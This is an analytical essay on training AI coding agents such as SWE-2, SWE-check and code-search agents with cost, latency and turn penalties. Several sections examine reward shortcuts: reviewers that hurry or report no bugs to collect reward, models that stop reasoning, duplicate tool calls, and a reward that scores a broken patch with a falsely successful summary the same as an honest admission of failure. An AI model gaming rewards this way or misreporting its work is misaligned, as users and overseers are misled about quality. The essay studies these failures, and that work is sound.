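Cognition tuned each price to the base model's *Pareto frontier*, the set of options for which no other option is both better and cheaper. On a chart of solve rate against cost, the frontier typically rises steeply and then flattens, because each further dollar adds less to the solve rate. Its slope at any point is the number of percentage points that one more dollar adds there.

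The next table shows an invented base model with three effort levels. Moving from medium to high effort gains three points per extra dollar, and from high to max gains one. A λ of 0.02 therefore fits the slope around high effort, while medium needs a higher λ and max a lower one. The last three columns show the average reward at three values of λ.

| Base model's setting | Average cost | Solve rate | Reward at λ = 0.04 | Reward at λ = 0.02 | Reward at λ = 0.005 |
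|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | $2 | 44% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| High | $4 | 50% | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Max | $8 | 54% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

At a price of 0.04, medium effort earns the highest reward. At 0.02 high effort does, and at 0.005 max effort does. If each level trains with its own price, the model already spends the best amount for that price, so moving along the frontier can't raise its reward. It can raise its reward only by moving beyond the frontier, by solving more tasks for the same money or the same tasks for less. With a single price of 0.02 for every level, spending at the medium setting would rise towards $4 and spending at the max setting would fall towards it, so all three settings would end up behaving the same way.

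METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the same geometry to compare finished agents. For a given monetary value of a gain in score, each agent's best level of spending is the point where a line representing that exchange rate just touches its curve. Cognition instead starts with the spending it wants at each effort level and chooses the exchange rate that makes this spending optimal.

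Cognition says the method advances the whole frontier while preserving its shape. That holds if training raises the solve rate by the same amount at every cost, because the slopes then don't change, but it doesn't hold for every kind of progress. Suppose training halves every cost in the table, so that high effort costs $2 and max effort costs $4. At a price of 0.02, both now earn 0.46, so the model gets the same reward whether it saves the user $2 or spends it on four more points. Prices tuned to the base model can therefore lead the trained model to use part of an efficiency gain on longer runs.

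The slope is also hard to measure. If Cognition estimated the solve rates at high and max effort from 300 independent runs each, the difference between them would have a standard error of about four points, as large as the difference in the table. Running both levels on the same tasks or adding more runs would reduce the error. The slope depends on the mix of tasks too, because extra effort helps little on easy tasks. Prices that suit one set of tasks may therefore be too high for a user with harder tasks.

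### A straight line instead of a curve

SWE-2's penalty is linear, so a wasted dollar adds as much penalty in a long run as in a short one. Composer 2's curve flattens, so the same waste adds less in a long run. Cursor justified its curve by how people feel about waiting, while Cognition wants the reward to reflect what users pay, and bills grow linearly. Two runs with efforts of 3 and 99 have the same total effort as two runs of 51 each. A linear penalty gives both pairs the same average penalty, while the illustrative curve used earlier for Composer 2 gives the uneven pair an average of 10 and the even pair 12.4.

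A linear penalty can still let the agent work longer on hard tasks. Suppose λ is 0.02 per dollar. If an easy task has a 95% chance of success after $1 of work and another dollar would raise it to 96%, the agent should stop, because the extra work adds 0.01 to the expected reward and 0.02 to the penalty. If $5 more would raise the chance on a hard task from 20% to 40%, the agent should continue, because the extra work adds 0.20 to the expected reward and 0.10 to the penalty. The model has to estimate this benefit, whereas Composer 2's curve uses the length of the run so far as a sign of difficulty.

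However, SWE-2's cost penalty only covers what appears on the bill. Two agents that cost the same earn the same reward, even if one makes the user wait twice as long, or asks for forty approvals while the other asks for none. An agent would even earn more reward for preferring terminal commands, the fault that most annoyed Cognition about the Preview, if one long command used fewer tokens than several dedicated calls. Keeping an agent off the terminal takes some other reward, or training examples.

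As written, the formula penalises failed runs as well as successful ones. This fits the aim of reflecting users' costs, since users pay for failures too, but it makes some tasks not worth attempting. If an attempt costs $5 and λ is 0.02, the agent gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 10%. The threshold is 20% when λ is 0.04 and 2.5% when λ is 0.005. If the penalty did teach SWE-2 to give up early, the model should do so most often at medium effort and on the hardest tasks.

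Giving up early is sometimes right, because a user whose task the agent can't do is better off finding out after $1 than after $10. But *S* is 0 whether the agent admits it failed or submits a broken patch with a summary that says it works, so this formula alone gives the agent no reason to be honest about failing.

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which Cursor avoids, would also cancel the effect of the different prices when every run at a task succeeds. An agent at max effort would then be under as much pressure to economise as one at medium.

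### Kimi K3's budgets and separate experts

The base model for SWE-2 is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains and at several effort levels, which Moonshot AI's developer documentation lists as low, high and max. K3 could therefore trade cost against performance before Cognition trained it, which gives Cognition a cost-performance frontier whose slope it can measure.

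Moonshot trained these levels differently. According to Cognition, it made a separate expert model for each combination of domain and effort level. In *Kimi K3*, a set of independent study notes on the technical report, Diogenes / Oratis count nine experts, which matches three domains at three levels. Moonshot then merged the experts by on-policy distillation, in which the final model attempts tasks itself and training moves its probability for each next token towards that of the relevant expert. This resembles the correction Cursor used for Composer 2.5, except that the target comes from another model instead of from the same model with a hint.

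Cognition also says that Moonshot gave each problem its own token budget, which changed during training. Under the usual kind of budget scheme, an agent with a budget of 30,000 tokens loses reward only if it uses more than that. A last test run that fits within the budget doesn't reduce the reward, whereas under SWE-2's penalty it would. But an agent that could finish with 10,000 tokens has no reason to do so. The developer also has to find a sensible budget for every problem, and one that is too tight can do harm, as the strict budget of Abdelaziz and colleagues seemed to on one benchmark.

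Cognition presents its method as the simpler and more principled one, since it needs only one price per level and one training run. Because every effort level uses the same weights, a better way to debug that the model discovers at max effort may also help it at medium. But bad habits can spread in the same way. If the model learns at medium effort to skip a final check on small fixes, only the effort label keeps it from doing the same at max. Separate experts can't influence one another like this until Moonshot merges them. Both effects are conjecture, and testing them would require comparing the two methods on the same base model.

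Other developers have used both approaches. According to Raschka, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for each reasoning mode, each with its own context window and length penalty, then distilled them into one model, DeepSeek V4. Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model on many effort levels together, putting a number between 0 and 1 in the system message and adjusting the penalty per token to match. Raschka guesses that the reward subtracted this penalty from a score for the answer, which would give it the same form as SWE-2's reward, with tokens in place of money. NVIDIA taught Nemotron 3 Ultra its medium-effort mode mostly by having it imitate another model's answers, and adjusted rewards for length on only about 2.5% of its reinforcement learning prompts. Cognition adds to these methods a rule for setting the size of the penalty.

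### Shorter runs on a different base model

Cognition compared SWE-2 with SWE-1.7 on the 100 tasks of FrontierCode 1.1 Main, part of its own coding benchmark, with three runs per task. SWE-1.7 took 127 steps per run on average. SWE-2 took 53 at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at max. The medium setting still scored higher than SWE-1.7 and cost 81% less.

That saving is larger than the 58% cut in steps, partly because long runs are disproportionately expensive. If an agent rereads its whole conversation at every step, the amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so 58% fewer steps would reduce reading by about 83%. Caching and different prices per token complicate the comparison, so the closeness of this estimate to the actual saving may be a coincidence.

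Cognition attributes the largest part of the gain to more focused exploration, meaning that SWE-2 is better at judging which parts of the codebase matter for a task. At medium effort, it made its first real edit at a median of step 18, compared with step 48 for SWE-1.7. Subtracting these medians from the mean run lengths leaves about 35 steps after the first edit for SWE-2 and 79 for SWE-1.7, though mixing medians and means makes these figures approximate. The later part of the run, which includes the edits, builds and tests, therefore also shrank by more than half. This reduction could come from less exploration between edits, less testing, or both.

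From internal use, Cognition has the impression that SWE-2 tests more thoroughly than its predecessors. It says the model is better at writing end-to-end tests of an implementation, and that when challenged it works out a conclusion afresh instead of repeating it. If so, the shorter runs did not come from careless checking, but Cognition gives no figures for these observations. It also says the model plans more, explores more and uses more complex verification at high and max effort than at medium. A user who picks medium effort for a delicate change is therefore choosing to accept less checking.

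Cognition believes that the cost penalties helped to produce SWE-2's behaviour. The comparison with SWE-1.7 cannot show how much they helped, because the base model changed at the same time. The scores Cognition published show how much difference a base model can make:

| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
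| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Kimi K3 beat SWE-1.7 on all of these benchmarks even before Cognition trained it. On DeepSWE, it already had 30.8 of the 35.3 points by which SWE-2 surpasses SWE-1.7. On FrontierCode, where Cognition counted the steps, K3 accounts for only 2.2 of the 8 points, so Cognition's training evidently mattered more there. But models with similar scores can explore quite differently, and Moonshot had already trained K3 under its own token budgets. Those budgets may partly explain SWE-2's shorter runs.

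The cost penalty should be smallest at max effort, where the frontier is flattest, yet SWE-2 took 29 fewer steps there than SWE-1.7 did. The penalty is therefore a weak explanation for that part of the reduction, and a more capable base model is a better one. SWE-2 took a further 45 fewer steps at medium effort than at max. Both levels use the same model, so the change from K2.7 to K3 can't explain this difference. SWE-2 may still have inherited it from K3, which already worked for different lengths of time at different effort levels.

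Comparing K3 with SWE-2 in the same harness, level by level, would remove the effect of the base model. Cognition's charts make this comparison for cost and score, and they show the whole frontier improving after training. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of other changes in training. For SWE-2, Cognition also tripled the number of training environments, added exercises in following instructions, and used earlier checkpoints of the model to make its verifiers less likely to accept incomplete solutions. A better-trained agent makes fewer mistakes and so needs fewer steps to repair them, regardless of the penalty. To isolate the penalty's effect, Cognition would have to train K3 on the same tasks with and without it, and count the steps, tests and abandoned attempts at each effort level.

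## SWE-check: why speed was rewarded only after skill

SWE-2's penalty is based on what a run costs. Five months before SWE-2's release, Cognition had trained a smaller, specialised model, SWE-check, with a penalty based on how long the user waits. SWE-check looks for bugs in a code change while the programmer is still at the keyboard. In *Introducing SWE-Check* (April 2026), Feng, Ling and colleagues describe how Cognition built it with Applied Compute, a company that trains specialised models for businesses. They found that rewarding speed from the start tended to produce a fast but superficial reviewer, and training for skill first worked better.

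A programmer starts SWE-check with a keyboard shortcut in Windsurf, Cognition's code editor. The agent reads the latest changes, looks up related code with its tools, and returns a list of bugs with suggested fixes. In one example, a new configuration flag changes a program's output from timestamps to fractions. Each changed file is consistent on its own, so the agent has to trace the value through three files to find the bug.

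For training, the developers collected commits that had introduced bugs into public projects. The agent starts with the project as it stood at one of these commits and has to find the bugs. In a project called goose, the code held a lock while it waited for a function that might need the same lock, so the program could hang. A later pull request had fixed the fault, so the developers knew what the agent should have found. If the answers come only from such fixes, a real bug that nobody has fixed would count as a false alarm.

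Cognition's staff first tried existing models in the same harness. According to Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one good enough to ship, but it was too slow and expensive for a tool that people use constantly.

### Missed bugs and false alarms

SWE-check's base reward combines two scores. *Precision* is the share of reported bugs that are real, and *recall* is the share of real bugs that the agent reported. If a change contains two bugs and the agent reports four, one of them real, its precision is 0.25 and its recall 0.5. If the change contains no bugs and the agent reports none, both scores are 1. If the agent reports bugs in a change that has none, or reports none in a change that has some, both scores are 0.

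A language model first checks whether any reported bug combines two separate issues. If one does, the whole run scores 0. Without this rule, the agent might write one vague entry that matches several bugs.

The developers wanted to raise a standard combination of average precision *P* and average recall *R*:

$$f_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β at 1, the formula weights precision and recall equally and gives the F1 score. Early versions of SWE-check used this setting and flagged many harmless changes when staff tried them. The developers then lowered β to 0.5, which gives more weight to precision.

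Some false alarms arose instead because the agent had no efficient tool for looking up a variable's definition. Testers noticed that it kept reporting bugs that such a lookup would have ruled out. The developers added tools for finding definitions and references, both in Windsurf and in training, and trained the model again. A penalty on waiting would discourage these lookups, so it could also lead to more false alarms, even though the reward has separate parts for speed and accuracy.

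### From an average score to a reward for one run

The formula scores a whole set of runs, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each run. Applying the formula to each run and averaging the results gives a different score from applying it to the whole set. Suppose one run has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1. With β at 0.5, their individual scores are 0.56 and 0.24, which average 0.40. But average precision and average recall are both 0.6, so applying the formula to the pair gives 0.60.

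Feng and colleagues solve this with what they call reward linearization. Near the model's starting point, they replace the curved formula with a straight-line approximation, which says how much the score rises for a small gain in precision or in recall. A weighted sum of precision and recall does average correctly over runs. After rescaling, the reward for a run is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}P + R$$

It may seem odd that a score meant to favour precision leads to a reward that gives recall twice the weight. The reason is the model's starting point. Differentiating the formula shows that the weight on precision, relative to the weight on recall, should be

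$$\frac{R^2}{\beta^2 P^2}$$

With β at 0.5, this equals ½ when recall is about 35% of precision. The developers don't publish the starting values, but their weights imply that the model began with few false alarms relative to the bugs it missed. Recall was so much lower than precision that a gain in recall raised the score more than an equal gain in precision.

From the same starting point, β = 1 would have given a reward of ⅛*P* + *R*. Suppose a change has two bugs, and the agent has found one and suspects another. Reporting the suspicion would then raise the expected reward if it had more than an 11% chance of being right, compared with 33% under ½*P* + *R*. The lower threshold would produce many more false alarms, which fits what the testers saw.

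The approximation gets worse as the model improves. If recall caught up with precision, the formula would weight precision four times as heavily as recall, the opposite of the fixed reward's weighting. The developers say the proper weights did not change drastically during their runs, and suggest recalculating them when they do.

### Turning users' patience into a penalty

The developers estimate a run's waiting time from the number of tokens the model wrote and the number of turns in which it called tools. They then compare this estimate with data on how soon Cognition's staff did something else after starting a review with an early version of SWE-check.

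The first two columns of the next table come from a chart that Applied Compute published. The third gives the share of people who had moved on by the end of each interval. The developers rescaled this share to run from 0 for an instant response to 1 for the slowest. They did not publish the exact calculation, so the last column shows one possible calculation, which leaves out the people who moved on immediately.

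| Time until the user's next action | Count | Share who had moved on | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 137 | 25% | 0 |
| 1–5 seconds | 128 | 49% | 0.32 |
| 6–10 seconds | 56 | 60% | 0.46 |
| 11–20 seconds | 78 | 74% | 0.65 |
| 21–30 seconds | 39 | 81% | 0.75 |
| 31–60 seconds | 38 | 88% | 0.85 |
| 61–120 seconds | 35 | 95% | 0.93 |
| Over 120 seconds | 27 | 100% | 1 |

For an example with invented speeds, suppose the model writes 1,000 tokens a second and each tool-calling turn takes one second. A run with 8,000 tokens and 12 turns takes 20 seconds, for a penalty of 0.65. If the agent made the same calls in two turns, the run would take 10 seconds and the penalty would fall to 0.46. If it also wrote only 3,000 tokens, the run would take 5 seconds and the penalty would be 0.32. (The developers interpolate between the midpoints of the intervals, which would change these figures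 somewhat.)

This penalty flattens as runs get longer, as Composer 2's does, but its shape comes from users' behaviour instead of a chosen formula. The pressure to be fast is strongest in the first few seconds. Going from 10 to 20 seconds adds 0.19 to the penalty, while going from 60 to 120 adds only 0.09. On a change with one bug, finding it and reporting nothing else earns 1.5. If the penalty has a weight of 1, which the developers do not specify, then after 10 seconds, searching for ten more is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of finding the bug by about 13 percentage points. After 60 seconds, searching for another minute needs to raise that chance by only about 6 points.

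The data are only a rough measure of patience. A quarter of the actions came at 0 seconds, before anyone could have grown tired of waiting. Some people may also have moved on because the review had finished, in which case the curve partly reflects the speed of the early version. The 538 actions came from staff testing their own company's product, who may be more or less patient than customers.

### Skill first, then speed

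The developers split the training into two phases that differed only in the reward. In the first, much longer phase, the agent received only the base reward, which did not depend on speed. The second phase added the latency penalty. The agent then wrote fewer redundant tokens and made more of its tool calls in parallel.

Feng and colleagues also tried a single reward that combined skill and speed from the start, but the model tended to settle on poor solutions. In their example, it became extremely fast and met the latency target, but its analysis was so shallow that it missed real bugs. They report that the two-phase method did better.

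The developers give no figures for this comparison. Readers can't tell how quickly the joint training went wrong, how many times the developers tried it, whether they tried a smaller penalty, or whether both methods had the same amount of computing power. The joint method may have failed in general or only with the weight the developers chose. Applied Compute's account repeats the finding in almost the same words, so it does not count as independent confirmation.

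### Why early training favours the shortcut

The developers explain that separate phases let the model understand the task before learning to work quickly. The reward's arithmetic suggests why the order could matter. A model can always finish sooner by stopping, but finding more bugs takes skill. The next table uses the penalties from above and invented success rates. It assumes that every change has one bug and that the agent gets the base reward only if it reports that bug and nothing else.

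| Stage | Type of review | Chance of finding the bug | Base reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before skill training | Careful, 20 seconds | 10% | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.50 |
| | Quick, 5 seconds | 4% | 0.06 | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| After skill training | Careful, 20 seconds | 60% | 0.90 | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| | Quick, 5 seconds | 20% | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |

The penalty is the same at both stages, but the better choice depends on the model's skill. An unskilled model's careful reviews succeed only one time in ten, so it gains more by hurrying, and every shorter run reinforces that behaviour. Once the model stops reviewing carefully, it can't get better at it, so it may never become skilled enough for careful reviews to earn more reward than hurried ones. Chen and colleagues worry for the same reason that early penalties teach a model to avoid tools.

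An even quicker shortcut is to report nothing. On a change without bugs, an empty list earns the full 1.5 with almost no latency penalty. If 30% of the training changes had no bugs, an agent that never looked at the code would average 0.45, more than the skilled reviewer in the table. The developers say that some changes may have no known bugs, but they don't say how many, or whether the agent learned this shortcut in the joint run.

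Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, observed a similar early shift towards brevity in mathematics. They gave a small model one reward for a correct answer and an equal reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 training steps, the model was earning nearly all of the length reward, while its correctness had dipped. In tests on a larger model, reducing the weight of the length reward to three quarters or half barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

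Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With the training algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose, adding this condition raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. It also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. This suggests that SWE-check's developers might have avoided the shortcut in a single phase by penalizing latency only when the agent found the bugs, though they do not report trying this. Even without the condition, the mathematics models recovered much of the accuracy they lost early in training, so an initial preference for brevity need not become permanent.

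An earlier experiment with ties to Cognition ended worse. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors and tried a length penalty on a 14-billion-parameter model. After 10 training steps, the model no longer wrote out any reasoning and its reward collapsed, so they dropped the penalty. This was a single attempt, but it shows how quickly a model may learn to skip its reasoning when length is penalised.

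An agent can also become superficial when effort isn't penalized. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a bug-finding agent called ARBITER on solutions to programming contests. In one experiment, they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether a solution would be accepted. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per run to less than one, and its accuracy on separate problems stayed between 56% and 58%. Since 85% of the training solutions were faulty, it could earn a high reward by calling nearly everything faulty. They fixed this by giving most of the reward for producing an input that made the faulty program fail. SWE-check's joint run might therefore have become shallow partly because of its base reward, although the first phase, which used that reward alone, apparently did not have this problem.

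The order of training may matter less than whether accuracy is protected while the model gets faster. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reverses SWE-check's order. Its first stage shortens a model's reasoning as far as possible without letting accuracy fall below that of a fixed reference model. The second stage improves accuracy while holding the length down. This method explicitly guards against gaining speed by sacrificing accuracy, whereas SWE-check relied on the skill its model had already acquired.

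### Choosing when to stop

In SWE-check's second phase, latency at first fell with almost no loss of performance, but further reductions lowered performance more noticeably. This would fit an agent that first cut repeated reasoning and sequential calls, and only later cut work that helped it find bugs, though the developers do not break down the savings this way.

SWE-check's developers could stop the phase earlier to get a slower, better model or later to get a faster, weaker one, and they used the data on users' behaviour to choose. SWE-2 instead lets users make that choice by setting an effort level.

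The need to choose a stopping point makes it less clear why two phases worked, since the second phase combined skill and speed in one reward, much as the failed joint training did. The skilled model may have avoided the shortcut because careful reviews now earned more reward, as in the table, or the phase may have been too short for the shortcut to take over. Running the phase much longer would help distinguish these explanations. If performance levelled off, the model's starting skill was probably enough to prevent the shortcut, but if performance kept falling as the analysis became shallower, stopping in time was essential.

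ARBITER's training followed a similar course. Deng and colleagues penalised a long run only if it scored well and at least a quarter of its group shared the top score, so failures and rare successes were not penalised. With this penalty on throughout, the median run shrank from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, and the agent then broke 62.3% of the faulty programs. As the median fell further, to 12,900 tokens, the success rate dropped to 59.1% and the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7.

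A three-point drop in one comparison could be partly chance. Deng and colleagues nevertheless switched the penalty on and off during training, so that the agent could again make long investigations. But over 50 steps without the penalty, the median run grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens, and the share of runs that the system aborted, nearly all for taking too long, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. ARBITER is the closest independent parallel to SWE-check, but it does not replicate SWE-check's main finding, because Deng and colleagues did not compare joint training against training for skill first and speed second.

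### How good the fast reviewer was

Feng and colleagues compare SWE-check with Opus 4.6 on two sets of bugs. The first is a random sample of held-out tasks from the same source as the training data. On these, SWE-check trailed Opus 4.6 by 0.09 in F1 score before training and matched it afterwards. The second set consists of bugs that Cognition collected in its own codebase. Training narrowed the gap there from 0.49 to 0.29, which still left SWE-check far behind.

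The second set is the better guide to how SWE-check would perform on unfamiliar company code. A model can score higher on the first by learning which kinds of fault are labelled as bugs in the training data, a skill that may not carry over. Neither result shows how much skill the model lost in the latency phase, because the developers do not give separate scores for the model after the first phase. F1 also weighs precision and recall equally, although the developers had decided that false alarms mattered more to users. Two models with the same F1 could differ a good deal in how often they raise false alarms.

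SWE-check would be fast even without the second phase, because it is smaller than Opus 4.6 and runs on Cerebras hardware that can generate thousands of tokens in a few seconds. The headline claim that it is ten times faster therefore doesn't measure the effect of the penalty.

When Cognition launched Windsurf's review feature, it described SWE-check as up to ten times faster than a deep review agent "while preserving accuracy". That description fits the first set of bugs but not the second. Windsurf's *Quick Review* documentation describes SWE-check more modestly, as a free, lightweight option for common problems, and recommends GPT 5.5 or Opus 4.7, which users pay for by the token, for more thorough reviews. Programmers have to decide in advance which changes need a thorough review, because when SWE-check lists no bugs, the code may be clean or the agent may have missed one.

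## Parallel work: SWE-grep, CodeGrep and Kimi K2.5

SWE-check's latency penalty led it to make more of its tool calls in parallel. Developers can also train for parallel work by limiting the number of turns or penalizing each one, so that an agent with a lot to look up does best by requesting several things at once. Another method is to reward parallelism directly. Cursor and Cognition attribute the parallel calls of Composer 2 and SWE-1.6 to length penalties, but neither company measured that effect separately.

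A limit on turns usually doesn't penalize extra calls within a turn, so the agent has no reason to avoid useless ones. A reward for parallelism encourages the agent to divide up work even when this doesn't help.

### SWE-grep: four turns of up to eight calls

SWE-grep finds the files and lines in a codebase that are relevant to a request, and a larger coding agent then carries out the request. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* that Cognition's agents often spent more than 60% of their first response to a user on this kind of search. The search commonly takes an agent 10 to 20 turns.

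Cognition gave SWE-grep at most four turns, three for exploring and one for the answer. In each turn it can make up to eight parallel calls, such as text searches, file-name searches and file reads. Raising the searches per turn from four to eight let the developers cut the turns from six to four with no loss of performance. They describe this as needing fewer tool calls, but an agent that filled every turn would make 24 searches under the old limits and 32 under the new ones. Parallel calls save waiting time but may increase the total amount of searching.

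The reward is the average of two retrieval scores, one for files and one for lines. Each combines precision and recall with the formula that SWE-check later used, and Cognition's evaluation sets β at 0.5, which favours precision. If two files are relevant, an agent that returns only one of them scores 0.83 for files, while an agent that returns both along with two irrelevant files scores 0.56. Pan and colleagues chose this weighting because irrelevant code harmed the main agent more than missing code, which the agent could usually find with a few more searches.

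Although this reward does not count calls or turns, SWE-grep made more parallel calls as training went on. Pan and colleagues stress that they did not explicitly encourage this. The turn limit encouraged it indirectly. If each search has an independent 10% chance of finding the right file, three searches find it 27% of the time and 24 searches find it 92% of the time. The agent has only three turns to explore, so it can make 24 searches only by running them in parallel.

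### Duplicate calls and guesses

ZenML's summary of Cognition's talk says that the number of parallel calls rose with the reward, and concludes that the model had learned that such calls are useful. The rising count is weak evidence for this, because small models also quickly reached the maximum number of calls, and Pan and colleagues found that they used them badly, for example by repeating the same search.

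Training may even encourage such repetition for a while. Runs with eight calls tend to score higher than runs with one, because some of the eight are useful. The algorithm then reinforces everything in those runs, including the duplicates, so a model can learn to make eight calls before it has eight different things to look for.

A tight turn limit can also push an agent to guess. If it needs a search result to know which file to open, it can save a turn by guessing the file's name and sending both calls together. *ParaAgent* (2026) compares parallel and serial agents using general software tools instead of code repositories. A 4-billion-parameter agent that made parallel calls while ignoring dependencies between them did no better than an agent that worked serially. The paper's own agent runs only independent calls in parallel, and it beat the strongest other agent of that size by 12.2 points.

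To deal with the duplicates, Cognition scaled each run's advantage by its average number of calls per turn, so that the model would learn to use a few calls effectively before moving on to more. This suggests that runs with many calls counted for less, but Cognition doesn't publish the formula.

The developers also stopped any run that contained a malformed call and gave it a reward of 0. The retrieval score can't fall below 0, so such a run never earns more than one with valid calls. Cursor's live training lacked this protection while it discarded runs with malformed calls.

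On Cognition's own test of code search, SWE-grep and a smaller version matched or beat leading models while taking about a tenth of the time. This is poor evidence of how much time parallel calls saved, because every model had the same limit of four turns and eight calls per turn. SWE-grep also generated 650 tokens per second and the smaller version 2,800, compared with 140 for the next-fastest model.

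Cognition's other check is more useful because it measures completed tasks. A coding agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a random selection of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks with and without the search agent. It solved the same number both ways, but took significantly less time with the search agent. This suggests that faster searching did not make the final results worse, though part of the time saved again comes from faster hardware and tools.

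### CodeGrep's scaling formula

*CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search agent built from a 14-billion-parameter model and gives its reward formulas. The agent has the same limits of four turns and eight calls per turn. It passes a short list of files to a separate coding agent, which the developers did not train.

They trained three versions. The first multiplies the reward by a factor that falls when the average number of calls per turn, $\bar{c}$, exceeds four:

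$$R = \frac{F_{\text{files}} + F_{\text{lines}}}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\max(1,\; \bar{c}/4)}$$

A run that averages eight calls per turn loses half its reward. If its retrieval score is 0.9, it receives 0.45. A run with four calls per turn and a score of 0.5 receives more, so training favours it despite its worse retrieval.

The formula also gives the agent a reason to take more turns. If it makes sixteen calls over two turns, it averages eight per turn and its reward is halved, but spreading those calls over four turns lowers the average to four and avoids the penalty.

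The second version leaves the reward alone and scales the advantage:

$$A_i' = A_i \sqrt{\min(\bar{c}_i/4,\; 1)}$$

The factor is 0.5 (the square root of ¼) for an average of one call per turn, and 1 for an average of four or more.

This scaling makes training adjust more in response to parallel runs, whether they went well or badly, rather than giving parallel calls a bonus. Suppose two runs average one call per turn and two average four, and each pair contains one success and one failure, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. After scaling, the runs averaging one call per turn have advantages of +0.25 and −0.25, while those averaging four keep +0.5 and −0.5. Each pair still adds up to zero, so training favours neither number of calls. An agent that pads its turns with duplicate searches therefore gains nothing on average, unless the padded runs also find better answers.

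The third version keeps this scaling but scores only files, not lines. The downstream coding agent did not need line ranges. Many training labels also lacked line ranges, because they came from files that earlier agents had found useful but the human fix had not changed.

### What changed between the versions

The next table compares the three versions. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the model it started from. The last two rows give the downstream coding agent's results on SWE-bench Verified. Without a search agent, that agent solved 25.8% of the issues and used 631,000 tokens per solved issue.

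| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Lowers the reward above 4 calls per turn | Shrinks the advantage below 4 | Shrinks the advantage below 4 |
| What the reward scores | Files and lines | Files and lines | Files |
| Drift late in training | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Peak average length of output in training (smoothed) | about 880 tokens | about 1,150 tokens | 300–400 tokens |
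| Turns per search | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Issues solved | 27.0% | 26.6% | 27.0% |
| Tokens per solved issue | −0.6% | −7% | −19% |

Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that an efficiency signal should act on the advantage, because scaling the reward distorts the comparison between runs and tripled the drift. Their experiment doesn't isolate that choice, because the direction of the scaling also changed between versions 1 and 2. Version 1 penalises turns with many calls, while version 2 reduces the influence of turns with few. A formula that rewards spreading calls out would be expected to produce the large number of turns seen in version 1, whether it scaled the reward or the advantage. A fairer test would apply the same function of calls per turn to the reward in one version and to the advantage in the other.

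The explanation for the growth in length has a similar problem. The developers suggest that scaling the advantage implicitly rewarded long outputs in version 2, but version 3 used exactly the same scaling and its outputs stayed short. The two versions differ only in the retrieval score, so scoring the lines must have contributed to the growth, unless the difference was due to chance, which is possible because each version had only one training run.

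The evidence that CodeGrep saves work is better than the evidence that it helps solve more issues. The coding agent solved 129 of the 500 issues without CodeGrep and 135 with version 3. It solved 96 issues both ways, 39 only with CodeGrep and 33 only without it, and the difference between 39 and 33 could easily be chance. On the 96 issues solved both ways, CodeGrep cut the agent's rounds of interaction by 9% and its tokens by 15%. The headline savings of 15% and 19% are larger, but they partly reflect differences in which issues were solved.

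CodeGrep also offers some support for Cognition's preference for precision. When the developers instead gave the coding agent files found by BM25, a standard keyword search with a precision of 0.375, it solved slightly fewer issues than with no search help (25.2% compared with 25.8%) and used 21% more tokens per solved issue. Even a fast search agent can therefore slow down the whole job if it sends the wrong files.

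### A small charge for each turn

SWE-grep and CodeGrep limit the number of turns, but neither reward charges for turns within the limit. Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, combined a looser limit with a small penalty. Their agent, based on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, can take up to ten turns with five parallel calls in each. Its main tool finds code by meaning, so the agent can describe what it is looking for without knowing the exact names in the code. Its reward is

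$$R = R_{\text{task}}\left[1 - \min\left(0.08,\; 0.01\max(0,\, T-2)\right)\right] + R_{\text{format}}$$

where *T* is the number of turns. The first two turns are free, and each further turn removes 1% of the task reward, up to 8%. The task reward is the F1 score for the files the agent returns. An answer with no correct files therefore earns a task reward of 0 however quickly the agent gives it.

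The format term subtracts 0.5 if the agent never searches or never submits an answer, which blocks the fastest shortcut. Like Cursor with Composer 2, the developers also did not divide by the standard deviation.

The training curves show the agent settling at about two searches and three turns per run after a few hundred updates. The agent trained with the penalty scored 67.3 on file-finding tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the same as one trained without it. On a second benchmark covering seven other programming languages, it scored 53.4, while the agent trained without the penalty scored 54.0. Lasbordes and colleagues averaged five test runs for each score but appear to have trained each agent only once. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty did little harm to accuracy. They also report that the penalty made runs much shorter, but they don't give the number of turns for the agent trained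 without it, so the comparison doesn't show how many turns the penalty saved.

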